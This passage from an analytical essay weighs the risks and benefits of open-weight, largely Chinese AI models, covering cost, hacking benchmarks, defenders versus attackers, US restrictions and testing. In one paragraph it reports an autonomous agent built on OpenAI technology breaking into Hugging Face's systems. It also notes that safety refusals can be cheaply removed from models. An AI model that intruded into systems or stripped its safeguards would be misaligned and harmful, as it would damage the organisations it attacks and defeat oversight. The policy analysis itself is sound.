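The investigation found that the Chinese models were popular for practical reasons. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. In August, 60% of the American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. This figure is a poor measure of the whole market because OpenRouter's customers may not be typical and it excludes companies that run models on their own machines.

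Uren finds the chairmen vague about the dangers. They warn of problems that ordinary security tests might not detect, which could be true of any AI system. Their evidence of growing dependence on Chinese suppliers is stronger. But dependence is a different problem from misuse, and replacing Chinese open models with American ones would do little to reduce misuse, because people could remove the American models' refusals just as cheaply.

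### Whether other models already offer the same ability

The marginal-risk test is sound in principle. If an attacker can already get equally good help elsewhere, withholding one more model prevents little harm. But the result depends on what the attacker can actually use, so the existence of a closed model with the same ability does not by itself show that the added risk is small.

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was slightly better at hacking than GLM-5.3, but Anthropic had limited it to trusted defenders. On the harder of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded, while Kimi K3 and V4.1-Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware. GLM-5.3 therefore gave attackers without access to Mythos Preview an ability that these other open models did not offer. Publishing another model with V4.1-Flash's abilities would have added much less.

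The risk a release adds also depends on which models are already available. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, a second model with the same abilities would add almost no risk. But small additions accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten developers, one after another, each published a model 10% more capable than the best available one, the last model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the one they started from.

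### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The best evidence for the defenders' case comes from July 2026, when an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company tried to analyse data from the attack with leading American models, but they refused because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

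OpenAI then brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access program, which gives approved defenders fuller use of its models. This suggests that a closed model can serve defenders if the provider checks them in advance. But a company may discover only during an attack that it needs this help. An open model is available immediately, and a small organisation can use it without a provider's approval.

Analysts drew different lessons. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the financial firm Robert W. Baird, said American developers should redesign how they grant access instead of removing safeguards. These positions are compatible for closed models, but they don't settle whether to publish a more capable model, because publication would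 help attackers as well as defenders.

The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between fields. A software company can use a model to find a flaw, write a repair and send it to millions of computers within days, although many organisations are slow to install them. Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. The example is hypothetical, but the difference in speed is real. Even if openness helps defenders in software, that is a weak reason to publish a model that is dangerous in biology.

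### Whether one country's restrictions can work

The United States can control what its agencies buy, and probably what their suppliers use, but it can't remove Chinese model weights from the internet. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an outright ban on freely available open models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Chan and Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security suggest using procurement rules and publishing findings about security risks.

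Pressure without a ban can change what companies do. Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open models because of geopolitical risk. But Cursor now belongs to SpaceX, which trains its own models. A startup without a parent company's models to turn to would have to pay more or accept a weaker model.

Leading American companies can still give defenders time to prepare for misuse by not publishing their most capable models. Open models recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by about four to seven months, so defenders would have roughly that long before an open model catches up. That is long enough to repair a great deal of software but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. The delay could become much longer if Beijing adopts the restrictions it has been considering on overseas access to China's leading models.

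Chip controls might also slow the next Chinese model, but they can't affect one that is already public, because anyone can alter it with a handful of chips. Amodei accepts that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because they would endanger China too. No such agreement exists, so a purely American testing requirement would reduce the number of dangerous open models without eliminating them.

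### Concentrated power and misuse

If only a few companies control the most capable models, they can raise prices, withdraw products and decide who gets access. Chan and colleagues warn that wealthy companies and governments could use such models to influence what the public believes. They suggest that civil-society groups with their own tuned models could check facts and resist that influence. Mishcon de Reya also warns that restricting open models may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

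Open weights reduce this concentration only partly. A hospital or newspaper can use and adapt an open model without permission, and nobody can take its copy away, but building the next model still requires millions of dollars and a research team. Many organisations also can't afford the hardware to run the largest open models and have to rent it from the same few cloud companies. A group that relies on new releases from DeepSeek or Moonshot still depends on a supplier that could stop publishing.

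Which of the two dangers matters more depends on the model. For most models, including V4-Flash on current evidence, open access has substantial benefits and appears to add little danger, so concern about concentrated power should weigh more. For a model that could help a novice cause a pandemic, keeping the weights private is better, even if it strengthens a few companies, because the possible harm is so great and defence is so slow.

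Applying that distinction requires tests, and whoever runs them gains power. If developers had to pay for tests as thorough as OpenAI's, only large companies might be able to publish capable models. If the leading companies set the standards, they could write them to exclude competitors. Publicly funded tests, with published criteria and an exemption for weaker models, would reduce both problems. The House chairmen have proposed shared testing facilities as part of their program for American open models, and the signatories of the July letter have asked the government to invest in shared testing tools.
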